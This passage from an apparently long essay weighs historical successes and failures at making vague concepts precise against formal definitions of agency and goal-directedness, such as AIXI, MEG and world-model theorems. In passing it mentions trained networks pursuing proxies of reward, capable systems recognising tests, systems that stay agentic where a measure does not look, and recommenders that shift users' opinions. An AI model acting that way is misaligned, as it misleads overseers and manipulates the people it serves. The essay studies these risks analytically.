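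The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls the probabilistic explication of confirmation "one of the success stories" of the philosophy of science. This refers to the definitions in terms of P(H | E) that Carnap distinguished in his second edition, which don't depend on c*. Bayesian philosophers take the probabilities to be an ideal agent's degrees of belief, and require little more than that these obey the probability axioms. Carnap was moving in the same direction, since he kept widening the range of functions he accepted. Maher adds that statisticians have built probability models for many realistic problems, whereas Carnap's systems covered only very simple ones.

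Both verdicts are defensible because they concern different aims. People can now say exactly what it means for evidence to raise the probability of a hypothesis, and they can calculate it once they choose a model. They can't calculate how probable the evidence alone makes the hypothesis, which is what Carnap wanted in 1950. The 2026 results also apply to the Bayesians' ideal agent if it has to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic.

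### Counting the failures

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging from the cases that survived a selection without allowing for those that didn't. Abraham Wald had to allow for it during the Second World War when he estimated how vulnerable bombers were from the damage on those that returned, because the planes hit in the worst places were missing from his data. The precedents for a theory of agency are also selected, as Altair's anonymous critic objected.

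Laplace's rule shows how much this could matter. A generous count gives seven successes: computability, information, probability, randomness, limits, temperature and causation. The numbers of failures in the table are invented for illustration.

| Failures left off the list | Probability that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8/9, or 89% |
| 5 | 8/14, or 57% |
| 15 | 8/24, or 33% |

If only the four cases above count as failures, the rule gives 8/13, or 62 per cent. If confirmation counts as a success instead, it gives 9/13, or 69 per cent. The rule also treats the attempts as interchangeable, which they plainly are not.

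Nobody knows how many attempts have failed, and a longer search through the archives would not be enough to find out. The number depends first on what counts as an attempt. Knowledge is one failure if we count concepts, but at least half a dozen if we count definitions. Counting definitions adds failures even for computability, since the primitive recursive functions turned out to be too narrow. It is also hard to tell a failure from a delay. Probability would have counted as a failure in 1912, when Poincaré doubted that anyone could define it satisfactorily, and infinitesimals would have counted as one until 1960. The criteria of empirical meaningfulness may be in that position now. Finally, the number depends on how much of its original aim an attempt must achieve, and competent people disagree about that in the case of confirmation.

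The four failures have no obvious common flaw that would set them apart from the successes and make the count unnecessary. They weren't all inexact, since Popper's and Ayer's definitions were exact enough for short proofs to refute them. That exactness was a merit of a kind, because nobody could have refuted a vaguer proposal so decisively. The four also failed in different ways. The definitions of knowledge did not match people's verdicts about cases, Popper's and Ayer's definitions could not do the job they were made for, and Carnap's did only part of its job, in a narrow domain.

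All four concepts are used to grade beliefs, statements or theories by how well they serve inquiry. Perhaps such concepts are hard to make precise because people want different things from inquiry. Calling something intelligent also grades it, and the definition of intelligence is disputed too. Calling something an agent grades it if agents have to be rational. But the evidence for this pattern is weak. All four cases come from twentieth-century philosophy, where people publish their failures in detail, and the pattern has exceptions. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of "species" without settling on one, although calling something a species doesn't grade it.

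## What have formal definitions of agency produced so far?

Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed exact definitions of agents, goal-directedness and intelligence. Most are too recent to count as successes or failures, but we can already compare them by what people have proved, measured or built with them, and by whether people other than those who proposed them have used them. By that standard, expected utility theory, the oldest, is far ahead of the others, though it is little help in recognising an agent.

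### Choosing between lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described an agent by its preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the four conditions they placed on these preferences.

1. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
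3. Small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences.
4. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such an agent behaves as if every outcome ω had a utility u(ω) and it wanted the highest average:

L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω).

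An agent's preferences determine its utility function u except for the zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences.

Economists use the theory to analyse insurance and auctions. AI developers use reinforcement learning to train programs to maximise their expected reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour.

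People often violate the fourth condition. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m), and the second implies the opposite. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that current AI agents don't satisfy such rationality assumptions either.

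A bigger problem with defining agency as utility maximisation is that the definition excludes nothing. If an outcome can be a whole history, any behaviour maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. A stone lying still would then count as perfectly rational, because it maximises the function that assigns 1 to lying still.

### An ideal agent that nobody can build

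Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first published in 2000, derives them using Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) describes it as the optimal Bayesian agent for all computable environments.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure the intelligence of any policy π:

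Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is π's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy when all computable environments count, so it doesn't set AIXI apart. They also showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform badly. Suppose the machine gives most of the weight to an environment where sitting still earns a small reward and any other action permanently ends all reward. AIXI will sit still, and because it never tries anything else, it never finds out that it was wrong. In prediction, enough evidence outweighs the choice of machine, but here the choice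 can prevent the agent from collecting that evidence.

The intelligence measure has the same dependence and can't be computed exactly. Skill in complicated environments also adds almost nothing to the score. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 binary digits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Researchers have built rough approximations to AIXI, including one that learned to play a simplified version of Pac-Man in 2011.

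### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. Orseau and colleagues turned his idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour: a device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. If the two kinds give the observed behaviour probabilities M_d and M_g, and we start from even odds, then

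P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to one that it was an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple rule.

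The method needs a limit on the rules that devices may follow. If a device can be any program, it can contain a planner, so the device explanation is at most a constant longer than the agent explanation. The evidence for agency then stops growing, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also considering computing time.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a method that looks only at what a system does may mistake the rock for an agent with the goal of stopping the water.

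### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

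0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. Heading left now gives it a 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to heading left is an agent, but a clockwork mouse that keeps heading right is not. The rock isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, experiments of this kind reveal which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They used the result to correct an earlier safety analysis of recommender systems. That analysis had proposed rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, and concluded that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers train the model on past clicks, its predictions depend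 on how people's opinions respond to recommendations. The system then adapts to that response, so by this definition it influences people in a goal-directed way.

Under this definition, a network with fixed weights is generally not an agent because it won't adapt after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent instead. A language model may still qualify if it adjusts to what it reads. Their method also treats a human and a robot with the same goal as one agent, and its results depend on which variables the investigator includes.

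*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM, 2025) adapts the definition to grade systems from thermostats to people. It relies on the definition's wording but not the algorithms.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

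In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. To predict the mouse, we need a model of something that pursues cheese imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so that the model assumes nothing else about the mouse. This gives

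P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the mouse's choice is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. These scores equal 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

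The measure doesn't change if we double all the utilities, and it is zero for any goal that the system can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a decision affects next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An evaluator may therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the result. In a simulated grid of 40 squares, the measure fell as the policy became more random. It also fell when the target was larger, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

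A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, though a minus sign would fix that. The choice of variables is a harder problem. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, which is the same problem as with the stone. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text. Conversely, the score may be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out what the system is pursuing.

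### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine three cases: a grid with no cheese, a stone in place of the mouse, and a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. These examples seem weak, because zero is a sensible score when behaviour can't provide evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MEG's rule about goals outside a system's influence may deal with some of them.

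Their argument is stronger when they ask what the mouse's goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always divide a goal further. They also consider two mice that watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

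This shows that "how goal-directed is it?" is incomplete until somebody specifies the variables and the possible goals, just as Bertrand's question was incomplete until somebody specified how to pick the chord. It doesn't show that the answer is arbitrary once they are specified. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

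Levine reports the stricter limit that behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goals and its beliefs, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. For example, a drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a wrong map, or a correct map and the goal of stopping traffic.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the goals are known and asking what the agent must know about the world. They define an agent by its competence. For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that one can then work out from the agent's choices alone the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

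√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose a robot's push opens a door 30 per cent of the time. We let the robot choose between two goals, that at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed or that more than k do, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A perfectly competent robot picks the more probable goal, so it chooses "more than k" when k is 29 or less and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. We can infer from this switch that a push succeeds with a probability of about 0.3.

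If P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents contain world models, meaning models that predict what each action will do. The result doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, and the researchers proved that one can recover nothing about the probabilities from those agents.

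This is probably the most striking theorem in the field, but "contain" is a strong word for what it shows. The agent's choices determine the model, but the agent need not store anything like a map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem also takes the goals as given, so it doesn't help anyone find out what an AI system wants.

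The result that general agents contain world models has attracted work from outside the original team. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. The paper also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough for the result to hold. Levine asks mathematicians to work out how many observations a related theorem would require if each showed only a single action, as it would in practice.

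### Betting on unproved theorems

Expected utility theory also assumes that an agent can calculate everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, drops this assumption. It treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a daily market that runs while a slow process proves more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

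Suppose the market prices the statement "this digit of π is a 7" for digits too far along to calculate in time. If the price stayed at 0.2 and only a tenth of those digits were 7s, a trader could profit by selling every day. The prices must therefore approach 0.1 unless the digits have a pattern that an efficient trader could use.

*Logical Induction* proves, as its main result, that computable logical inductors exist. It also proves that their prices eventually settle on values that obey the laws of probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls this a partial solution. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong for any finite number of days. It offers no guarantee to someone who must decide today whether to rely on one unproved statement. Mercier and colleagues object to guesses that eventually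 settle but give no sign of how close they are, and that objection applies here too.

### The proposals of 2026

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for agency. The system's state must not fully determine its action, the action must make a difference to what happens next, and predicting outcomes must not be exactly as hard as inferring what led to them. A monitor based on these quantities detected 89 per cent of disturbances to a simulated running robot, while one that tracked the robot's reward detected 44 per cent. But the first condition excludes any program that always makes the same choice in the same situation, even if it plans well.

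Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that definitions in Dennett's style vary with the observer and don't explain what starts an action. They distinguish systems that pursue goals from those that switch between goals, those that generate goals, and those that determine their own acts, and try to formalise the last kind. Other groups don't seem to have taken up either proposal yet, but both are less than a year old.

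*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. Chen finds prediction the most promising but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how predictions benefit the predictor, and proposes a definition that adds the ability to benefit from them. Chen admits that only the future can show whether a definition is fruitful, and judges the candidates partly by whether they are testable. That is reasonable for new definitions, but it means that the verdict in favour of Chen's own proposal is a forecast.

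Other researchers think the basic concepts are still missing. In a September 2026 survey, Levine invites mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in AI systems. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that computer scientists have good concepts for programs whose behaviour somebody specified in advance, but not for programs that decide what to do in pursuit of a goal. Foster's own definition of agency is in words. Goals were already hard to define in 2018, when Biehl gave exact definitions of an entity, an action and a perception in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* but left the pursuit of goals undefined.

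### Do the definitions agree?

Formal definitions of agency have converged to some extent. Levine compares expected utility theory with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution g over observations. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. If we set the utility of an observation x to log g(x), minimising this kind of surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. The two theories still differ because active inference also assigns value to information itself.

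Definitions of what counts as an agent agree much less. The table applies three of them to the same objects.

| Object | Agent or device | Adapts to new consequences | Choice, effect and asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | No, unless we include its designers | No |
| Go-playing network with fixed weights | Agent | No, unless we include its training | No, if it always makes the same move in the same position |
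| Rock that happens to fit a pipe | Possibly an agent | No | No |

Disagreement about trained networks matters because safety researchers want to understand them, though disagreement about thermostats may not. Turing's definition of computability, by contrast, picked out exactly the same functions as the existing definitions.

### A thin record or an early success?

In 1914, Axel Thue posed a problem about rewriting strings of symbols. Eleven years after computability was formally defined, Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently used the definition to show that the problem has no general solution. Four years after information theory was introduced, David Huffman, then a student, found the most efficient way to code individual symbols. Four years later, so many people were using the theory that Shannon wrote his warning about the bandwagon.

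Orseau and colleagues' definition is now eight years old and Kenton and colleagues' is four. They have led to a corrected safety analysis, some experiments on grids and one adaptation at IBM, but apparently not to the solution of any well-known problem that predates them. There is also less outside use than there seems to be, because researchers at DeepMind wrote or co-wrote the papers on devices, adaptation, MEG and world models, and Tom Everitt is an author of the last three. Comparing these definitions with Turing's or Shannon's is harsh, since few new definitions in any field do as well, and MEG is only two years old and the world-model theorem only one. But AIXI's lack of practical use is harder to excuse, because it is 26 years old.

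One could argue that expected utility theory is already a successful explication of agency. It is exact and simple, it has supported many theorems, and people in several fields use it every day. Much of the newer work also depends on it. Orseau and colleagues' agents maximise a utility function, and MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour. Expected utility theory is also close to the kind of neutral calculus for agency that the precedent of Kolmogorov's axioms suggested, because people can use it without agreeing on what a goal is.

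Each view is right about a different explicandum, much as with "confirm". Expected utility theory explicates consistent choice, once somebody has specified the chooser, the options and the outcomes that count. Economists can usually do this, because they know which firm they are studying and can assume that it seeks profit. Safety researchers start with a trained network and must find out whether it has goals and what they are. MEG comes closer to that task, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing it may be intractable for systems much larger than their grid.

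## What made the successes possible, and does agency offer the same conditions?

Economists can use expected utility theory because they already know who is choosing and what the options are. People who made other vague concepts precise also started with advantages, and the historical cases suggest five that may have mattered.

Making a concept precise is easier when there are examples that nearly everyone classifies the same way. For example, everyone agreed that a person can do long multiplication by rote. It also helps to have a problem that people can state but can't solve without the definition, such as Hilbert's decision problem. Sometimes the necessary mathematics already exists, as measure theory did for Kolmogorov, or people are free to drop part of the old concept, as Shannon dropped meaning. There may also be a way to find out that a definition is bad, as when Regnault found that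 mercury thermometers gave different readings under the same conditions.

The table checks each condition against the seven successes and, in the last four rows, the four failures.

| Case | Agreed examples | Problem that needed the definition | Mathematics ready | What people dropped | How mistakes showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Yes | Decision problem | Yes | Limits of time and paper | Ackermann's function |
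| Information | No | Capacity of a noisy line | Yes | Meaning | Error rates |
| Probability | Yes | Partly: Hilbert wanted axioms | Yes | What the numbers are about | Frequencies, paradoxes |
| Randomness | Only extreme cases | No | From 1936 | Short strings | Partly: Ville's sequences |
| Limits | Yes | Which series to trust | Yes | Motion, infinitesimals | Abel's series |
| Temperature | Yes | No: thermometers already served | Only for the last stage | Felt warmth | Regnault's comparisons |
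| Causation | Yes, for effects of actions | Effects without experiments | Yes | Causes of single events | Randomised trials |
| Knowledge | Mostly | No | No | Nothing | Gettier's cases |
| Closeness to the truth | Yes | No | Yes | Many comparisons | Tichý and Miller's proofs |
| Empirical meaningfulness | Mostly | No | Yes | Everyday "meaning" | Church's proof |
| Degree of confirmation | Partly | No | Yes | Realistic languages | "Grue", Putnam's proof |

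Information became precise without agreed examples, since most people would say that a page of English contains more information than a page of random letters. Physicists measured temperature for two centuries before they had the mathematics to define it. Three conditions hold, at least in part, for all seven successes: the mathematics was ready by the last stage, people dropped something, and they could discover mistakes. But every failure except knowledge also met all three conditions. We know that all four failures failed because people discovered the mistakes in them.

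The clearest difference is that none of the four failures had an outside problem that the definition was needed to solve. When there is such a problem, people can tell when to stop refining the definition. Shannon's colleagues could accept his measure once it gave them the capacity of a line, but philosophers could test a definition of knowledge only by checking whether it agreed with every verdict about every case. Randomness and temperature are exceptions to this pattern, and anyone who chooses conditions after seeing the results can find some that fit. Eleven cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter.

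### Which things are agents?

Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, published *We are confused about agency* on 17 February 2026. A commenter listed about twenty things and asked which were agents. Wyeth said yes to a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, the company Amazon and the AI model Claude, and no to evolution by natural selection. Wyeth considered a thermostat at most a very weak agent, and the United Kingdom an agent only from some points of view. Another commenter thought AI models are not agents at all, because they respond to prompts and don't set their own goals.

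Some biologists define agency differently. *Biological agency*, by DiFrisco and Gawne, describes the view that every organism is capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity, whether or not it has a nervous system. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a reply on the science writer Philip Ball's website, suggests that agency may be the key property that distinguishes living matter. That usage would count a bacterium as an agent but presumably not Claude.

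Disagreement about borderline cases need not matter if the cases of interest are clear. Logicians in the early 1930s had not settled every question about computability, but the procedures that interested Hilbert were much like long multiplication, a clear case. Although nobody doubts that a dog is more of an agent than a stone, the systems that interest safety researchers are among the disputed cases of agency.

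### Does any problem need the definition?

Wyeth thinks "agency" is too broad a target and would rather work on narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, or what it would mean to design a powerful learning program whose knowledge people can read.

The question about correction could become agency's counterpart to Hilbert's decision problem. Someone who found a design that reliably accepts correction could demonstrate it without defining "agent". But proving that no sufficiently capable agent can be relied on to accept correction would require a definition, because the claim covers every possible agent, including those nobody has thought of. Hilbert's problem was much closer to exact, though. Logicians already knew precisely what a formula and a proof were, so "procedure" was its only vague word. In the question about correction, "agent" is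 vague, and so are "reliably", "allow" and "correct".

In their paper's subtitle, DiFrisco and Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program". They reject, as unsupported by current biology, the claim that neither an organism's mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. According to the reply, they mistake agency for a theory meant to compete with ordinary biological explanations, and biologists could at least conceivably identify the mechanisms that make something an agent. This last claim is modest, and it still doesn't specify a problem that biologists can't solve without the concept.

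### Momentum or fitness?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum by an equation and prove theorems about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its whole environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since human reasoning and neural networks are both messy. Historical precedent made him optimistic about describing things mathematically in general, but he was less optimistic about intelligent thought. He took his opponents to be more optimistic about intelligent thought than about other subjects.

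Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, replied that biologists can define fitness quite precisely, as an expected number of descendants, and routinely use it in mathematical models. Ngo answered that one can define intelligence in the same way, as expected performance on many tasks. That definition gives a way to measure intelligence, but he wanted a model of how it works.

Kosoy also distinguished a theory of minds in general from a description of one mind. We can expect a fairly simple theory of which shapes continents can have, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy went further and argued that rationality must have a simple theory because it is even more fundamental than physics, since we need it to find the laws of physics. Ngo, posting as ricraz, pointed out in their debate that we use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics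 is far more complicated than the game.

Ngo's example is a good answer to the claim that whatever is fundamental must be simple. It doesn't affect the point about coastlines, so we still don't know how much a general theory would tell us about any particular mind. Kosoy takes complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, as a model. It can show programmers that they should expect to solve only small or special cases of a problem, though it doesn't give them the best method for solving it.

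Another commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and the methods that take about n^2.4 are more complicated still. Kosoy expected that either mathematicians can find and understand an essentially optimal method, or the methods become endlessly more complicated as they improve and mathematicians can prove this. If intelligence is like the second case, researchers could have a theory of why capable minds are hard to understand without understanding any of those minds.

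Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this didn't matter much for his work. Biologists value the concept of fitness without having a formula for it. Demski compared agent foundations to looking for the theory of evolution, which explains why so many different animals resemble one another.

His critics answered that such a theory supports only short chains of reasoning. For example, we can infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. But logic gates, the simple switching circuits inside a computer, behave so predictably that engineers can build a search engine many layers above them without thinking about the gates. Demski accepted that the crux was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support such layers, which Shah doubts.

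Ngo later restated his objection, saying that "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and that if "perfect rationality" doesn't either, studying ideal agents may reveal little about real ones. An unreachable ideal can still be useful, as Thomson's perfect engine was, if people can work out how far real things depart from it. Demski replied that MIRI was already moving away from perfect rationality, since logical induction is about reasoners with limited computing power.

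Ngo has since written that the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore help with alignment. This view is more optimistic about general principles than his 2018 essay, but it implies that researchers should look for them in real societies as well as in theorems about ideal agents.

### Is agency like life before Darwin?

There is plenty of mathematics for ideal agents, including probability, decision theory and the theory of computation. Wyeth doesn't expect a very clean theory of real agents, which have limited time and memory. Different models may suit different aspects of agency, just as different mechanisms keep different organisms alive.

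Two commenters, whom others in the discussion call Richard and Tsvi, disagreed. Richard thought flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better theory, as flaws in older physics were. He added that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as one removes the limits. Wyeth answered that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition gives no reason to think such a theory exists. Wyeth is right about the logic, and Richard acknowledged that they disagreed about what to expect before seeing the evidence.

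Computer scientists took a similar step from ideal to limited resources when they went from Turing's definition to P. P matches feasible computation only roughly but has been very fruitful, which suggests that a theory of limited agents could be useful without being especially clean.

Tsvi disputed Wyeth's claim that researchers already have most of the concepts they need, and pointed out that biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal. They had Linnaeus's system for classifying species and could easily have thought that nothing fundamental was missing. Even in 1900, biologists didn't know about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. Wyeth wondered whether the same standard would have made Lamarck's mistaken theory of adaptation look well developed, but suspected that agency today is better understood than biology was in 1800.

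Tsvi's comparison shows that experts may not notice when they lack an important concept, but not that they lack one now. It also suggests a different kind of success from Turing's. Darwin explained how species change and adapt without defining "life", and biologists still have no agreed definition of it. If agency resembles life, researchers might discover important general principles without needing an exact definition of an agent.

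### What could a definition leave out?

A definition of agency could drop consciousness, free will and moral responsibility, but goals are harder to drop because they are what safety researchers most want to know about. The definition could also decide borderline cases by convention. Wyeth goes further, treating agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan in order to steer towards narrow targets, and holds that AI safety doesn't need a sharper definition.

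Leaving things out of a definition is also riskier when people use it to select or train systems. Zoologists could ignore what whales share with fish because whales don't change in response to being classified. If developers train AI systems to score low on a measure of agency, they may get systems that are just as agentic in ways the measure omits. This problem led Wentworth to ask for definitions that survive optimisation.

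Mistakes in a definition of agency should in some ways be easier to find than mistakes in definitions of causation were. A researcher can copy an AI system and run it thousands of times with one detail changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient two treatments at the same moment. Researchers can also write a simple planning program with a known goal and check whether a proposed definition identifies that goal.

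Some definitions can't fail such tests because they exclude nothing. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* raises this objection to defining agents as maximisers of utility. A commenter on Wyeth's essay asked whether a theory of agency could rule out that physics is an agent. Physicists can often calculate a moving object's path by finding the one that minimises a quantity called action, so one could describe nature as pursuing the goal of least action. A useful definition has to give some reason to reject that description, or at least to prefer another.

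More careful definitions of agency can be tested, but a definition that works for small programs may still fail for systems too capable to experiment on safely. Such systems may also recognise when they are being tested.

### Building systems to fit the definition

People build AI systems, so they could try to build them to fit a definition, which zoologists could not do with whales. Engineers did this with computers. The voltages inside a chip vary continuously, but engineers designed the circuits so that each voltage reliably counts as a 0 or a 1. As a result, a laptop behaves almost exactly as the theory of computation describes, apart from its finite memory.

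Wyeth observes that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. No program can determine for every other program whether it halts, but anyone can write a program that counts down from ten and see that it will halt. Aircraft are a similar case, as a commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out. A full account of how birds work would be very complicated, but engineers can build machines that are simpler and more reliable than a bird, fly faster, and carry more.

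Tsvi doubted that one can design a single mind to have predictable effects without understanding minds more generally. Unlike a program that counts down from ten, a mind that can change itself may not keep the parts its designers relied on, so they would have to know which parts last.

The comparison with computers fits trained neural networks much less well. Developers write the training procedure and choose the data and the rewards, but training sets the network's billions of internal numbers. A network trained to earn a reward may instead pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. The training procedure can therefore fit a definition exactly and still produce a network that does not.

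Theory has had some influence on how people train networks. Ngo wrote that, as far as he knew, learning theory had not played an important part in the success of deep learning. Kosoy replied that it had played a minor part, citing deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Deep Q-learning adapts an older algorithm, and mathematicians had proved that the older algorithm's estimates become correct under certain conditions. But the proof applies only when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation, and it doesn't carry over to neural networks in general.

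Developers can also put a network inside an ordinary program that supplies a goal, prompts the network for a plan and allows only certain actions. They can write the outer program to fit a definition and check that it does. This gives them control over which actions the system can take, but the network still produces the plans, and a harmful plan may consist entirely of permitted actions.

A developer could build an agent directly from a theory instead of training a network, but Wyeth notes that such systems tend to be impractical compared with less principled machine learning. They can also become opaque as they learn, as approximations to AIXI do. Computer engineers didn't face this trade-off, because the universal machine that Turing's theory described was also the most useful kind to build.

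## How long did the successes take?

A theory of agency will do little for safety if it arrives after the AI systems it was meant for. The seven successes roughly indicate how long such a theory might take, but the answer depends heavily on the starting date. The table uses two: when people first put the idea to serious use, and when somebody first tried to define it exactly or posed a problem that required a definition.

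| Concept | First serious use | Search for a definition | Definition | Years from use | Years from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | 1900, Hilbert asks for a general method of solving certain equations | 1928, decision problem | 1936 | 36 | 8 |
| Information | 1924, Nyquist | 1928, Hartley | 1948 | 24 | 20 |
| Probability | 1654, Pascal and Fermat's letters on gambling | 1900, Hilbert asks for axioms | 1933 | 279 | 33 |
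| Randomness | 1919, von Mises | 1919, von Mises | 1966 | 47 | 47 |
| Limits | 1665, Newton | 1754, d'Alembert | 1872 | 207 | 118 |
| Temperature | About 1610, thermoscopes | 1848, Thomson | 1854 | About 240 | 6 |
| Causation | 1920, Wright's diagrams | 1739, Hume | 1995 | 75 | 256 |

The successes took a median of 75 years from first use and 33 years from the start of the search. For temperature, the two starting dates give durations that differ by a factor of about 40.

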